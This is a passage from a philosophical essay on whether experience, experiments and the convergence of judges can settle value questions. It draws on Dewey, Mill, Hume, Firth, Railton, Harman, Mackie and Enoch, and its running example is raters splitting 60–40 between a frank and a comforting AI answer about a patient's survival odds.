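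Bentham's theory offered Mill no remedy. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover and, according to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, led him to think that cultivating character and feeling is an essential part of a good life. Anderson reads this as a test that Bentham's conception of the good failed. A conception passes if it gives people an understanding of themselves that they find compelling and that can explain and resolve their predicament, including why they fell into crisis and how they recovered. This test requires more than Dewey's prediction that one will value the result, because it also requires an explanation.

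The evidence comes from one life, with nobody to compare it with. Mill described his state of nerves as one that everybody is liable to now and then, so he might have become depressed under any philosophy and recovered without Wordsworth. A follower of Bentham could also say that Mill's education was a bad way of producing pleasure, and that pleasure could still be the only good. Mill's experience counts more clearly against bringing up a child by Bentham's theory than against the theory itself.

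### The standard for a good result

Dewey's test seems to assume what it is supposed to establish. The woman's month counts as a success only if freedom from stomach ache is worth any loss of flavour, and the month does not show that it is. Critics conclude that Dewey must either assume some ultimate end or accept people's desires as they are, in which case they can learn from experience only how to get what they already want.

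Dewey replied that people test their ends along with their means. In one example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a bear on the other side looks hungry. After thinking this through, she no longer much wants to reach the lake. Her critic will say that she changed her mind because she already feared injury, and that nothing tested the fear. Dewey agreed that every decision takes something for granted as worth having or avoiding. He thought that people could question that assumption on another occasion, much as a chemist who relies on a thermometer today can check it tomorrow.

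The comparison works better for one person than for two. Chemists can check their thermometers against melting ice because they agree on its temperature, but raters may not share a standard. One rater might judge an answer by whether patients go on to make realistic plans, and another by whether they stay calm. Each could test A and B by their own standard and confirm their original choice. Dewey could ask the second rater to look at what happens to people who prize calm so highly. That might change the rater's mind, but the two could still end up with different standards.

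Another difficulty is why the final response should count at all. If desiring a thing does not settle whether it is desirable, liking the result of a test does not seem to settle whether the result is good. Eames argues that Dewey never adequately explained how immediate liking relates to reflective valuing. If they are separate kinds of experience, it is hard to see how either bears on the other, and if they differ only in degree, the theory may become a form of subjectivism. Dewey's account of good taste partly answers this. A connoisseur knows which features of a thing they like, and has enough experience to be confident that no further feature or consequence would spoil the liking. People's responses at the end of a test are likewise better informed than their initial ones, which is a reason to give them more weight. A moral realist could accept this and treat the responses as fallible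 evidence of a value that does not depend on them.

Some value judgements do not look like predictions. A rater may choose A because the rater thinks a sick person has a right to the plain truth, whether or not patients are glad to hear it. Dewey regarded the claims people make on one another as a separate source of evidence, and did not try to reduce rights to good consequences. He thought that new complaints could count against a principle, although some complaints are unreasonable. If patients who received B later objected that the system had tried to manage their feelings, he could count this in favour of the rater's principle. But Dewey's test does not apply to the judgement of a rater who thinks the right would exist even if no patient ever claimed it.

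### Results that only some people value

Ice cream may give one woman a stomach ache and do her brother no harm. Lewis did not think this made judgements of value any less true. He took an object's value to be its potential to produce good experiences, which depends on the circumstances and the person. "It's good" and "it isn't good" may both be true once the speakers say for whom. It remains uncertain how much we can infer about one person's experience from another's.

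W. V. Quine, who had been Lewis's student, thought such a test told us rather little. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we can expect the next piece to as well, but what pleases people varies too much between them and over time to support the same kind of inference. Lewis seems to have thought that such scepticism would leave nobody with good grounds for trying to improve their own life or anyone else's, which he considered absurd. Both have a point, because some responses vary much more than others. Almost everyone dislikes a stomach ache, while people's reactions to frankness about death may be much harder to predict. A study could measure how far a finding carries from one patient to another.

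Another reason for caution comes from Mill, who, on Swan's (2007) reading in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, held that a way of living can be best for someone simply because they chose it. If so, a choice that worked well for one person may work less well when imposed on another. An AI system that first asked patients how they wanted to hear the odds might do better than one that always gave A or always gave B.

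For cases where a single policy has to serve everyone, Lewis proposed adding up its effects on different people as if one person experienced them all. Suppose that frank answers make 60 patients better off by 2 units each and 40 patients worse off by 2.5. The gains total 120 and the losses 100, so Lewis's method favors frank answers. One person might well accept a loss of 100 for a gain of 120, but here the 40 who lose get none of the gain. John Rawls objected that Lewis had confused being impersonal with being impartial, and that questions of justice require impartiality. Even with perfect measurements of how each patient fared, the raters could still disagree about whether the policy was fair.

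### Experiments that change the judge

A person's values may change somewhat between making a prediction and judging the result. The man buying a suit expects to care more about style once he has a better-paid job. If he buys the expensive suit and is pleased with it a year later, either he was right about the suit or the job has changed his taste.

Dewey used this problem as an objection to measuring value by pleasure and pain. Someone whose conduct causes them pangs of sympathy can persist until the pangs stop. Their balance of pleasure over pain then improves because they have become callous. A doctor who gives bad news bluntly for twenty years may come to think it works well partly because they have stopped noticing patients' distress.

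The same problem affects experiments on whole communities. The industrialist Robert Owen presented New Lanark, the factory village he ran in the early nineteenth century, as an experiment that proved his social principles. Schliesser notes that Owen didn't share his protocols or data, and that the villagers learned his principles from an early age. Their approval would have been weak evidence for the principles, because the experiment included teaching people to approve of them. Mill's case is more informative in this respect, because he turned against Bentham's view even though his upbringing should have led him to endorse it.

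Dewey replied that the consequences to be judged include changes of character. Before endorsing a desire, he said, we should ask whether we, or an impartial observer, could approve of someone who had it. This would rule out the callous doctor's satisfaction, at least for anyone who values sympathy. But people also change for the better, and they sometimes disagree about which changes are improvements. A patient who wanted comfort in January and is grateful for candour in June may have grown wiser or merely got used to bad news. Researchers can record both judgements, what happened in between and how the patient explains the change, but they would still need another value judgement to decide which of the two to trust.

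### What a Deweyan test of the two answers would need

Some outputs have most of their effect while they are being read. Lewis called an object's value inherent when the good it produces can be found in the presence of the object itself, as with a painting. A rater who compares two poems has experienced much of what the poems are for. The value of an answer about survival odds depends much more on what the patient understands, decides, tells their family and thinks about at night over the following weeks. Raters can report how A and B felt to read, but the 60 votes for A and the 40 for B are forecasts if they are taken as judgements about which answer is better for patients.

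Some of these forecasts may be good ones. A nurse who has seen many patients receive bad news has past cases to go on, and Lewis would say that such a rater may be justified in choosing A before any trial. But the dataset records the nurse's choice in the same way as that of someone who has never known a seriously ill person. To test either forecast, a developer would need data that pairwise ratings do not contain:

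- A prediction from each rater, made in advance, about what A and B will lead to, for which patients, over what period, and how those patients will value it.
- Outcomes for people who asked the question about themselves and agreed to take part, with chance deciding which answer each received.
- Records of what the patients remembered, decided and did, kept separate from how they felt about it.
- The patients' evaluations before the answer, soon after it and months later, with their reasons and any regrets.
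- Complaints and judgements from others who lived with the results, such as relatives.

Even a well-run trial of this kind would have gaps. A patient can hear bad news for the first time only once, so no patient could compare A and B as the lactose-intolerant woman could compare her desserts. Researchers would have to compare groups, and group averages might hide patients who would have done much better with the other answer. Some patients would also die before the later interviews, and they might have judged a frank answer differently from the survivors.

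The trial could still show that many raters were wrong. If most of the 40 predicted that patients who received A would regret asking, and few patients did, those raters would have a reason to change their minds that they could not have found by reading the answers more closely. But the results might not settle the disagreement. Patients who received A might make better plans but sleep badly for a month, while those who received B might sleep well but put off decisions, with both groups equally glad of the answer they got. The 60 and the 40 could both have predicted this correctly and still disagree about whether the better plans were worth the lost sleep.

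## Whether enough experience would bring judges to agree

Raters who still disagreed after such a trial might agree if they had more experience, information or time to reflect. The convergence claim is that all judges with enough experience, information and reflection would give the same ranking of any two options. Weaker versions apply only to nearly all such judges, or only to some pairs of options. Because the claim is about what people would judge under these conditions, the 60–40 split doesn't refute it, and agreement among people who don't meet the conditions doesn't establish it.

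Philosophers who defend claims of this kind disagree about the conditions and about how the agreement would relate to value. Some treat it as evidence of a value that exists independently of the judges, much as agreement among witnesses is evidence of what happened. Others hold that such judges' preference for A is what would make it better. Imperfect judges can still provide useful evidence on the first view, but anyone who holds the second has to say exactly who the judges are, because their preference defines "better".

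### What the judges would need

Mill set the least demanding standard in *Utilitarianism*, where he argued that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that "all or almost all" people with experience of both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. His competent judges must know both pleasures and still be able to enjoy both. If they differ, the majority's judgement is final, because Mill saw no other way to decide, even when comparing the sharpness of two pains. This is a large concession, since a 60–40 split would settle the matter for the majority despite being far from "almost all". Mill also left it unclear whether the preference reveals the better pleasure or makes it better. He called it the "test of quality", which suggests that the preference is evidence, but he introduced it to explain what he meant by a difference of quality, which suggests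 that it is a definition.

A century earlier, Hume had asked more of judges in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He held that true judges of art have good sense, delicacy of feeling, practice, a wide range of comparisons and freedom from prejudice, and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste. Practice includes rereading the same work several times, because a first reading is hurried and confused, and florid writing often pleases at first and then becomes tiresome. Freedom from prejudice includes judging a work from the standpoint of its intended audience. A rater who spends one minute on the two answers, and thinks only of which they would like to receive themselves, meets neither requirement.

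Hume denied that beauty is a quality in objects, but he thought that some qualities in objects naturally please people whose faculties are working well. Beauty might therefore consist in the judges' agreement, or their agreement might be evidence of which objects have those qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that his old terminology is easy to read in conflicting ways.

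In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements as claims about how any ideal observer would react. According to an online summary from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, this observer knows every non-moral fact, has unlimited powers of perception, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because an observer who already knew what was right could not be used to explain what "right" means. If we extend his analysis to "A is better", two people who argue over A and B make incompatible claims about the same observers, so they really do disagree. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this point. But the theory requires all ideal observers to agree. If one favoured A and another favoured B, neither answer would be better.

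Full-information theories concern what is good for a particular person. They start from the observation that people's wishes tend to improve as they learn more. In an example from *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995), someone wants to see a man hanged until they learn that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. Richard Brandt, whose study of the Hopi came up earlier, proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid confrontation with "all available relevant information", a phrase that Velleman (1988) examines. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. A LessWrong forum post by crazy88 and another contributor shows why he needed to distinguish this from what the informed version would want for itself. A fully informed filmgoer already knows when the film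 starts and doesn't want to look it up, but would advise their ignorant self to do so.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, stresses that on full-information theories a person's informed desires make something good for them, rather than merely indicating that it is. But what is good for each person depends on the desires of their own informed self, so the theories don't require two people to agree. Norlin (1995) observes that readers easily confuse full information with a standpoint from which things look the same to everyone. One can accept full information as the standard without accepting that such a standpoint exists.

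In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Being fully rational requires true beliefs about everything relevant and desires that careful deliberation has made coherent. He also held that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, and that if they would not, there are no reasons of the kind moral judgements presuppose. He was hopeful about such agreement because people had resolved past disputes, such as the one over slavery, partly by argument. That history shows that argument can end some deep disagreements, but it does not show that perfect argument would end them all.

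### From agreement to confirmation

If one of the two answers is better, the argument from convergence to confirmation runs as follows:

- Judges who met the conditions would rank A above B.
- They would be more likely to do so if A were better than if B were better.
- Therefore the judges' agreement on A would confirm that A is better.

The second premise needs different support on the two views of agreement. If the judges' preference is what makes A better, the premise is true by definition, and their agreement would prove the conclusion. Only the first premise is then in doubt, because we have no ideal observers to consult, and agreement among somewhat better-informed people is only a clue to what ideal observers would think. If agreement is only evidence that A is better, the judges need not be ideal, but we need some reason to think that practice or information makes people judge value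 more accurately. That is difficult to check without an independent way of finding out which answer is better.

David Enoch argued in 2005 that people who define value by the preferences of improved judges have no good reason to improve those judges. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, even with a flat battery. Improving the judges therefore seems to assume that there is a right answer for them to find.

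Sobel replies with an analogy to a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester cleans the taster's palate between flavours, makes sure the taster is equally hungry each time and varies the order. The tester does this so that the taster knows what each flavour is really like, not to favour a particular answer. Sobel thinks informed desires have authority for a similar reason, since a desire based on a false picture of an option is not, in an important sense, a desire for that option. Enoch was not persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

 

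Sobel's reply is convincing when the question is what is good for one person. But a favourite flavour is a fact about one taster, and the test gives no reason to expect that another equally careful taster will have the same favourite.

### Differences that are nobody's fault

Hume did not expect even good judges to agree on everything. He thought their judgments would still vary with their temperaments and with the manners of their age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some people prefer concise, energetic writing, while others prefer a rich, ornamented style. Hume called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and said that no standard could decide between them. A preference for frank answers over comforting ones may be of this kind.

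A defender of convergence can answer that these differences affect only close comparisons. Hume himself said that they change how strongly people approve of a work without erasing every distinction between good and bad. A reader whose favorite poet changes from Ovid to Horace never thinks a bad poet the equal of either. Similarly, raters who disagree about A and B would probably all reject an answer that got the odds wrong. This supports a limited claim of convergence, but even cases that seem clear need care. Hume thought it absurd to treat John Bunyan as Joseph Addison's equal, and few critics would now share his confidence that Bunyan was the lesser writer.

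Hume also made no such allowance for morals. He thought readers should tolerate unfamiliar customs in old poems, such as kings cooking their own dinners, but not a poet who describes vicious conduct without condemning it. A rater who believes that sick people have a right to the plain truth will not accept that this belief is like a preference for Ovid. So raters may disagree about the answers and also about whether their difference is one of temperament or of morals.

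### Who counts as a qualified judge

Many people love poetry when they are young and later give it up for idler pleasures. They seem to have tried both and chosen what Mill considered the lower. Mill replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasure before they chose, since that capacity is a "very tender plant" and dies from lack of use. This may well be true of some. But if the only sign of the lost capacity is the choice itself, no one's choice of the lower pleasure could count as evidence against his view.

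Hume saw the danger and asked how anyone could tell true critics from pretenders. He answered that this is a question of fact, and used a story from *Don Quixote* to show how evidence might settle it. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both find it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key shows that both men have fine palates, whatever anyone thinks of the wine. One could similarly test whether Mill's lapsed readers can still follow a difficult poem. A developer could decide what qualifies a rater before looking at the votes, and apply the same standard to the 60 and the 40.

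This removes the crudest circularity, but the key shows only that the kinsmen could detect leather and iron. Hume also needed it to show that a trace of leather makes wine worse, and another drinker with an equally fine palate might enjoy it. Choosing the judges' qualifications also involves a value judgement. Hume thought all mankind would agree that good sense and freedom from prejudice are valuable, which is plausible. Firth's requirement that judges be dispassionate is more contentious, since philosophers disagree about whether emotion is a defect in a judge.

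### Whether one person could compare every life

Being fully informed takes more than a long briefing, because perhaps some things can be known only by living through them. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who had never had one. Sobel reports that in articles published between 1988 and 1995, he, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all doubted that anyone could perfectly forecast every life open to them.

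In his 1994 article, Sobel considered how a judge might experience several lives. If the judge lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how they experienced the later ones. If the judge forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, they would look back on each life from a very different standpoint from the one they had while living it. crazy88 and the co-author describe further difficulties Sobel raised. Recovering so many memories at once might drive the judge mad. The judge might come to see an ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. And since people's outlooks change, a person may have many informed selves who give conflicting advice.

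Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) considers choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, in which we come to value some of what we find in whichever life we choose. Norlin's review gives another of her examples, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life requires being a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that an unsympathetic person needs to care what a sympathetic adviser would want for them. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies to a related argument of hers by counting people's ideals among their motives, so that an informed judgement can connect with the kind of person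 they hope to become.

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such a judge is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that a theory could require all the information a person is capable of having, which would avoid the problem. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, describes two other replies. Anton Tupa argues that a judge could assess a life from factual knowledge without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise.

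These objections are strongest against theories that define a person's good by an ideal judge's preference. They are weaker against the view that experienced judges provide evidence, because someone who has lived two lives can say something useful about those two without knowing all the others. crazy88 and their co-author make a similar point about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for AI. Under this proposal, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and follow those wishes where they converge. crazy88 and their co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, each with a different history, and letting them vote and bargain. No version would have lived every life, which might rule this out as a definition of the person's good but not as a rough method of discovering it. However, a vote produces a decision even when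 the voters still disagree, so this method works around their disagreement without resolving it.

### Transformative experience

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about most. Having a child is often such an experience. In her best-known thought experiment, you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already become vampires, and they say they love their new lives but that you cannot understand what it is like until you join them.

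The vampires have all tried both lives and prefer the second, so Mill's test seems to favour becoming a vampire. But their agreement is no evidence that the new life is better if the change makes anyone who undergoes it love being a vampire, because they would then prefer that life whether or not it was better. In that case, the second premise of the argument for confirmation fails.

The best reply is that a change in values can be a way of learning. New parents who care about things that used to bore them may have discovered something worth caring about. We can't tell from the parents' agreement or confidence alone whether they have learned something or merely changed. Mill's requirement that judges still be able to enjoy both options addresses this problem, but few people meet it after a transformative experience. People who have returned to their old lives, such as former monks or emigrants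 who moved home, might help, but they are more likely to have been unhappy with the change.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That may be a sensible way to choose, but it does not show which life is better.

### Two people who have lived both lives

Ruth kept a bookshop in a small town for fifteen years and then flew relief planes for another fifteen. Daniel did the same things in the opposite order. They enjoyed both lives, remember them well and agree on the facts, including the dangers and the friendships. Ruth thinks the quiet life was better, and Daniel thinks the adventurous one was.

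Ruth and Daniel each prefer the life they led when young, so nostalgia might explain their disagreement. One could check by asking other people who had lived both lives, some in each order. If most of them preferred whichever life came first, the rankings would be weak evidence about which life is better. But suppose the order makes no difference, and Ruth and Daniel still disagree after years of discussion.

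Mill would want to hear from more judges and would accept the majority's verdict as final. He might not expect a clear majority, since he thought tranquillity and excitement were the two main constituents of a satisfied life and many people found either sufficient. He also thought only a diseased need for excitement makes calm seem dull, and only extreme indolence leaves people with no wish for excitement after a rest. He could use these remarks to disqualify Daniel or Ruth, but he would need evidence of disease or indolence other than the ranking itself.

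When judges disagree, Hume would look for prejudice or lack of practice. If he found neither, he would probably stop looking for a standard, as he did with readers who prefer Ovid and readers who prefer Tacitus.

On Firth's theory, at least one of Ruth and Daniel is mistaken. If every ideal observer would favour the quiet life, Daniel is wrong. If ideal observers would be divided, both are wrong, because neither life is better. On Brandt's and Railton's theories, both may be right, since the quiet life may be better for Ruth and the adventurous life better for Daniel. A comment on *Against utilitarianism* extends this to one person, suggesting that the two lives may be impossible to rank for someone whose informed selves would disagree about which to recommend.

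Smith could accept that Ruth and Daniel should live differently, because a person's temperament is part of their circumstances. Fully rational people could all agree that someone like Ruth should keep a bookshop and someone like Daniel should fly. But if Ruth and Daniel disagree about what a particular person should do in particular circumstances, on Smith's view either at least one of them is not fully rational or there is no fact about what that person has reason to do.

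That kind of disagreement arises if a niece asks them both for advice. Ruth recommends the bookshop and Daniel the planes, and she cannot follow both. A full-information theorist would say that the answer depends on what the niece would want if she knew what each life would be like for her. Ruth's and Daniel's experiences are both evidence about that, and the better evidence comes from whichever of them she resembles more. Raters are in a similar position when they choose an answer for a patient they have never met.

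The case of Ruth and Daniel shows that having lived both lives does not by itself guarantee agreement. Someone who insists that the two would agree after still more reflection needs a reason to think so. Because the case is invented, it cannot show how often experienced people end up like them.

### Less disagreement, and agreement for the wrong reasons

Experience can reduce disagreement without eliminating it. Suppose that 25 of the 40 raters who chose B had misjudged what it is like to receive bad news, while the other 15 care more about comfort. As the raters gained experience, the number choosing B might fall from 40 to 28 and then to 20, but it would stop at 15. The early figures fit either eventual agreement or a lasting minority, so a downward trend is weak evidence of where the number will settle.

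Raters can also learn without changing the size of the split. If 20 raters moved from A to B for good reasons and 20 others moved from B to A, the vote would still be 60 to 40. And people can agree only in words. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance in writing and condemns affectation, but that critics disagree about particular works. Raters who all say that a good answer is honest and kind may still choose differently between A and B.

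Agreement is also weaker evidence when judges copy one another. Suppose ten judges all favour A, and each had a 60 per cent chance of picking the better answer. If they judged independently, their agreement on A is about 58 times as probable when A is better as when B is better. If nine of them copied the first, the ratio is only 1.5, the same as for a single judge.

Hume tried to separate lasting merit from fashion by asking whether admiration survives among foreigners and later generations. He pointed out that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, despite changes in government, religion and language. This is better evidence of merit than a season's popularity, but the readers were not fully independent, since schools had taught many of them to admire Homer. Hume also observed that each convert to a great poet helps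 to make others. Some of these converts learn to notice and enjoy a fine passage once a friend points it out, while others only repeat the friend's praise.

One rater may switch to A after a nurse explains how patients misunderstood gentler answers, and another after seeing that A is ahead. The second rater may be acting sensibly, since the majority may know more, but a vote cast out of deference adds no evidence beyond the votes it follows.

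## Whether value facts explain what people judge

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman raised a doubt like the one about copied votes, but about moral judgements in general. If people's upbringing and feelings fully explain why they call an act wrong, then their judgement seems to be evidence about them and not about the act.

### Harman's comparison with physics

Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977), the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, grants that people test moral principles against cases. One such principle is that it is better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. It seems right when a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, but wrong when the doctor could save five patients only by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. Such tests compare the principle with our feelings about imagined cases, and Harman asks whether anyone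 can also test it against the world.

Suppose you turn a corner and see some children pour petrol over a cat and set fire to it. You see that this is wrong without working it out. Harman is willing to call this an observation. It depends on concepts you already have, but so do a physicist's observations. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, where charged particles leave visible tracks, may think "There goes a proton" only because of years of training.

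Harman says the two thoughts differ in what explains them. The physicist's thought is evidence of a proton only if a proton helps to explain why the physicist had it. Here it does, because the proton caused the trail and light from the trail reached the physicist's eye. If the physicist's expectations alone explained the thought just as well, it would be no evidence of a proton. You thought it was wrong to burn the cat because you saw the children do it and you hate cruelty. Adding that the act really was wrong seems to explain nothing more, so your thought seems to be no evidence that it was. Harman says that even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, they were probably moved by their belief that it was wrong.

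Harman thought moral facts might consist of other facts, so he did not conclude that nothing is right or wrong. He compared them to facts about the average American citizen, which never explain an observation of any particular American. We still have evidence for those facts because they consist of facts about actual citizens. Many everyday evaluations fit this pattern. A good watch, for example, keeps accurate time, which explains why it continues to match the time on the radio. Where interests differ, we have to say what the watch is for, since a heavy waterproof one is better for diving and a delicate one is better for a party. Harman could find no comparably clear account for the man in Room 306, whose interests conflict with those of five other people.

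Colours are a harder comparison for him, because nobody can define them exactly in terms of surfaces and light either. He says we keep mentioning colours because they make explanations much simpler, as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. He thinks that mentioning actual rightness or wrongness never simplifies an explanation in this way.

### Sturgeon's reply

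Nicholas Sturgeon, a philosopher at Cornell, answered in *Moral Explanations* that people use moral facts to explain things all the time. According to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, he thinks such facts explain why people act as they do. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* gives two examples: Hitler's depravity helps to explain why he ordered the extermination of the Jews, and the badness of slavery helps to explain how quickly the movement against it grew in the United States.

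Sturgeon argues that if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have obtained even if the assumption had been false. To test whether the wrongness of the children's act helps explain your judgement, we should therefore ask whether you would still have thought they were acting wrongly if they had not been. Two acts cannot differ in rightness alone, so the children would have had to do something else, such as wash the cat, for their act not to have been wrong. You would then probably not have thought it wrong, so the wrongness passes the test. It would fail for an observer who dislikes children so much that he thinks all their games are wicked. Sturgeon concludes that whether someone's judgements depend on the moral facts is usually an empirical question.

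Harman may have meant a different test, in which everything about the children and the cat stays the same except that the act isn't wrong. In that case, you would still have thought it was wrong. Sturgeon accepts this, but replies that protons fail the same test. If the physicist's whole theory were mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have seen the trail and thought "proton".

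The comparison with physics is fair but limited. Physicists with a badly mistaken theory can expect other observations to conflict with it, such as a particle track that bends the wrong way in a magnetic field. Someone with a badly mistaken view of cruelty may never observe anything that conflicts with it, unless living by that view turns out badly, as Dewey hoped it would.

Harman replied in 1986 that passing Sturgeon's test does not make a fact explanatory. Someone might think moral facts are epiphenomenal, meaning that they arise from other facts but have no effects of their own. This person would agree that you would not have objected to washing the cat, but would say that the fire and the cat's pain explain your objection. Harman wanted an account of how wrongness itself could affect what anyone thinks. Sturgeon's defenders can answer that physical facts also underlie every biological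 fact, and nobody rejects biological explanations for that reason. *Moral explanation* (Majors, 2007) discusses the limits of the counterfactual test but still argues that some explanations need moral properties. For example, "Slavery was unjust" may pick out what whippings, forced sales of children and bans on schooling had in common. A critic will say that people's belief in the injustice is enough to explain why they rebelled.

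Harman also sets too strict a standard for evidence. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm even though the storm does not explain the fall, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, the cat's suffering might both make the act wrong and cause you to think it is wrong. Your thought would then be evidence that the act is wrong, even though the wrongness did not cause the thought. But people learned to trust barometers by watching the weather afterwards, and nobody can check whether moral judgements track wrongness without relying on further moral judgements.

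This limits how far Sturgeon's reply supports using ratings as evidence of value. If a developer already accepts that frankness makes an answer better but has not read A or B, learning that experienced nurses prefer A is evidence that A is franker, and therefore better. But here the developer and the 100 raters have read both answers and know how frank each one is. They disagree about whether frankness makes an answer better, and the developer would have to assume that it does to use the votes this way.

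### Mackie's argument from relativity

Also in 1977, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* that there are no objective values. One of his arguments, from relativity, starts from the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and social classes. Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He found the variation "more readily explained" by such differences in ways of life than by supposing that people perceive objective values but mostly perceive them very badly. He attributed disagreement among scientists, by contrast, to inadequate evidence.

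Philosophers usually read this as an inference to the best explanation, in which we conclude that there are no moral facts because that hypothesis explains moral variation better than its rivals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement questions this reading because Mackie's explanation leaves open whether moral facts exist. People might approve of monogamy because they practise it, and monogamy might also be right. His explanation supports the weaker claim that variation does not help realists. That claim would matter more if ways of life also explained why people sometimes come to agree, as they largely have about slavery, and why they make moral judgements at all. Realists would then lose the support they hope to get from agreement, and Harman's challenge would be harder to answer.

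Enoch takes the argument's conclusion to be that moral opinions don't reflect an objective reality. Like most realists, he would rather explain the disagreement in other ways than accept that we can't know moral facts. Other realists mention self-interest, ignorance and lack of reflection, and he adds manipulation and people's reluctance to imagine themselves in someone else's position. To illustrate self-interest with an extreme case, he uses Peter Singer and Peter Unger's view that people who keep most of their money instead of giving it to famine relief are almost as bad as murderers. If they are right, most of us would have to give up our savings or our good opinion of ourselves to accept it, so it is not surprising that few people do.

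Enoch observes that people's moral views tend to match their interests, and that it would have been surprising if the South had condemned slavery while the North defended it. This is good evidence that interests shape moral belief, but it does not favour realism over Mackie's view, because people's interests usually correlate with their ways of life.

Some realists suggest that many disputed questions have no determinate answer. Enoch replies that this makes the disagreement harder to explain, because both sides are then wrong to be so sure. If neither A nor B is better, all 100 raters are mistaken, except any who would have chosen a tie if the form had included that option.

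How much Mackie's argument should lower someone's confidence in moral realism depends on how confident they were before. Suppose the disagreement we see is twice as probable if there are no moral facts as if there are. Someone who gave realism a probability of 50 per cent should lower it to about 33, while someone who gave it 90 per cent should lower it only to about 82. Enoch similarly concludes that the argument has limited force by itself.

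### Which arguments need radical disagreement

Several of the arguments in Enoch's survey rely only on the disagreement we already see, or on no disagreement at all. They do not depend on radical disagreement, the kind that would survive full information and faultless reasoning.

| Argument against realism | Disagreement it needs | Enoch's reply |
|---|---|---|
| If there were moral truths, they would be self-evident | Any real disagreement about them | Realists can deny that they are self-evident |
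| Ways of life best explain the variety of moral opinion | Widespread actual disagreement | Error and self-interest can explain it too |
| Wide agreement would have supported realism, but it is missing | A lack of wide agreement | Realism has other support |
| People have no agreed method for settling moral disputes | Actual disagreement about methods | This works only if disagreement already counts against realism |
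| Two people could disagree although neither reasons badly or lacks evidence | Possible radical disagreement | A realist can infer that one of them has gone wrong |
| Realists cannot explain how anyone could know moral facts | None | This is a serious challenge, but a separate one |

Enoch defends his reply about radical disagreement with an example from arithmetic. Joan and John, both clever and careful, do the same long calculation and get different results. We infer that at least one of them made a mistake, even if we cannot find it, because we already believe that the calculation has one correct answer. A moral realist can treat a moral disagreement in the same way. The argument from radical disagreement therefore has little force against someone who is already a realist, though Enoch accepts that it has some force against someone undecided.

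The reply protects realism but does not help settle disputes. Joan and John can usually find the mistake by rechecking their work. A realist who sees the raters split 60–40, however, can infer that at least 40 percent of them are wrong but cannot tell which group to correct.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Capable philosophers still disagree about free will, causation and moral realism, and physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. If such disagreement showed that there was no fact of the matter, none of these questions would have a true answer. Russ Shafer-Landau finds that implausible, since either some actions are both free and determined or none are. Enoch adds that philosophers also disagree about arguments from disagreement. Anyone who infers from persistent disagreement that a question has no true answer must therefore conclude that there is no true answer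 about whether that inference is sound.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two ways an argument can defeat itself. It may imply that its conclusion or one of its premises is false, which is fatal. Or it may imply only that nobody is justified in believing one of its premises. The premises could then still be true, though it would be odd to offer them as reasons.

Mackie is partly protected from the charge of proving too much, because he relied on the causes of moral disagreement and not merely on its extent. If physicists disagree because they lack decisive evidence, while people disagree about monogamy because they live differently, his argument does not carry over to physics. The argument may still apply to philosophy, since philosophers who differ over free will do not seem to be waiting for data, and some of their views may reflect where they studied. Mackie's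 defenders could accept doubts about parts of philosophy, or look for differences between fields. William Alston, for instance, suggested that philosophers who disagree about when a belief is "justified" may be talking about different things. The charge of proving too much works well against a quick inference from disagreement to the absence of truth, but answering Mackie requires examining what causes moral disagreement.

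### Sinhababu's exception for pleasure

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu thinks that disagreement discredits most moral beliefs but leaves one intact. In *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism* he argues roughly as follows:

- People disagree widely about morality, and when two people contradict each other at least one is wrong, so moral error is widespread.
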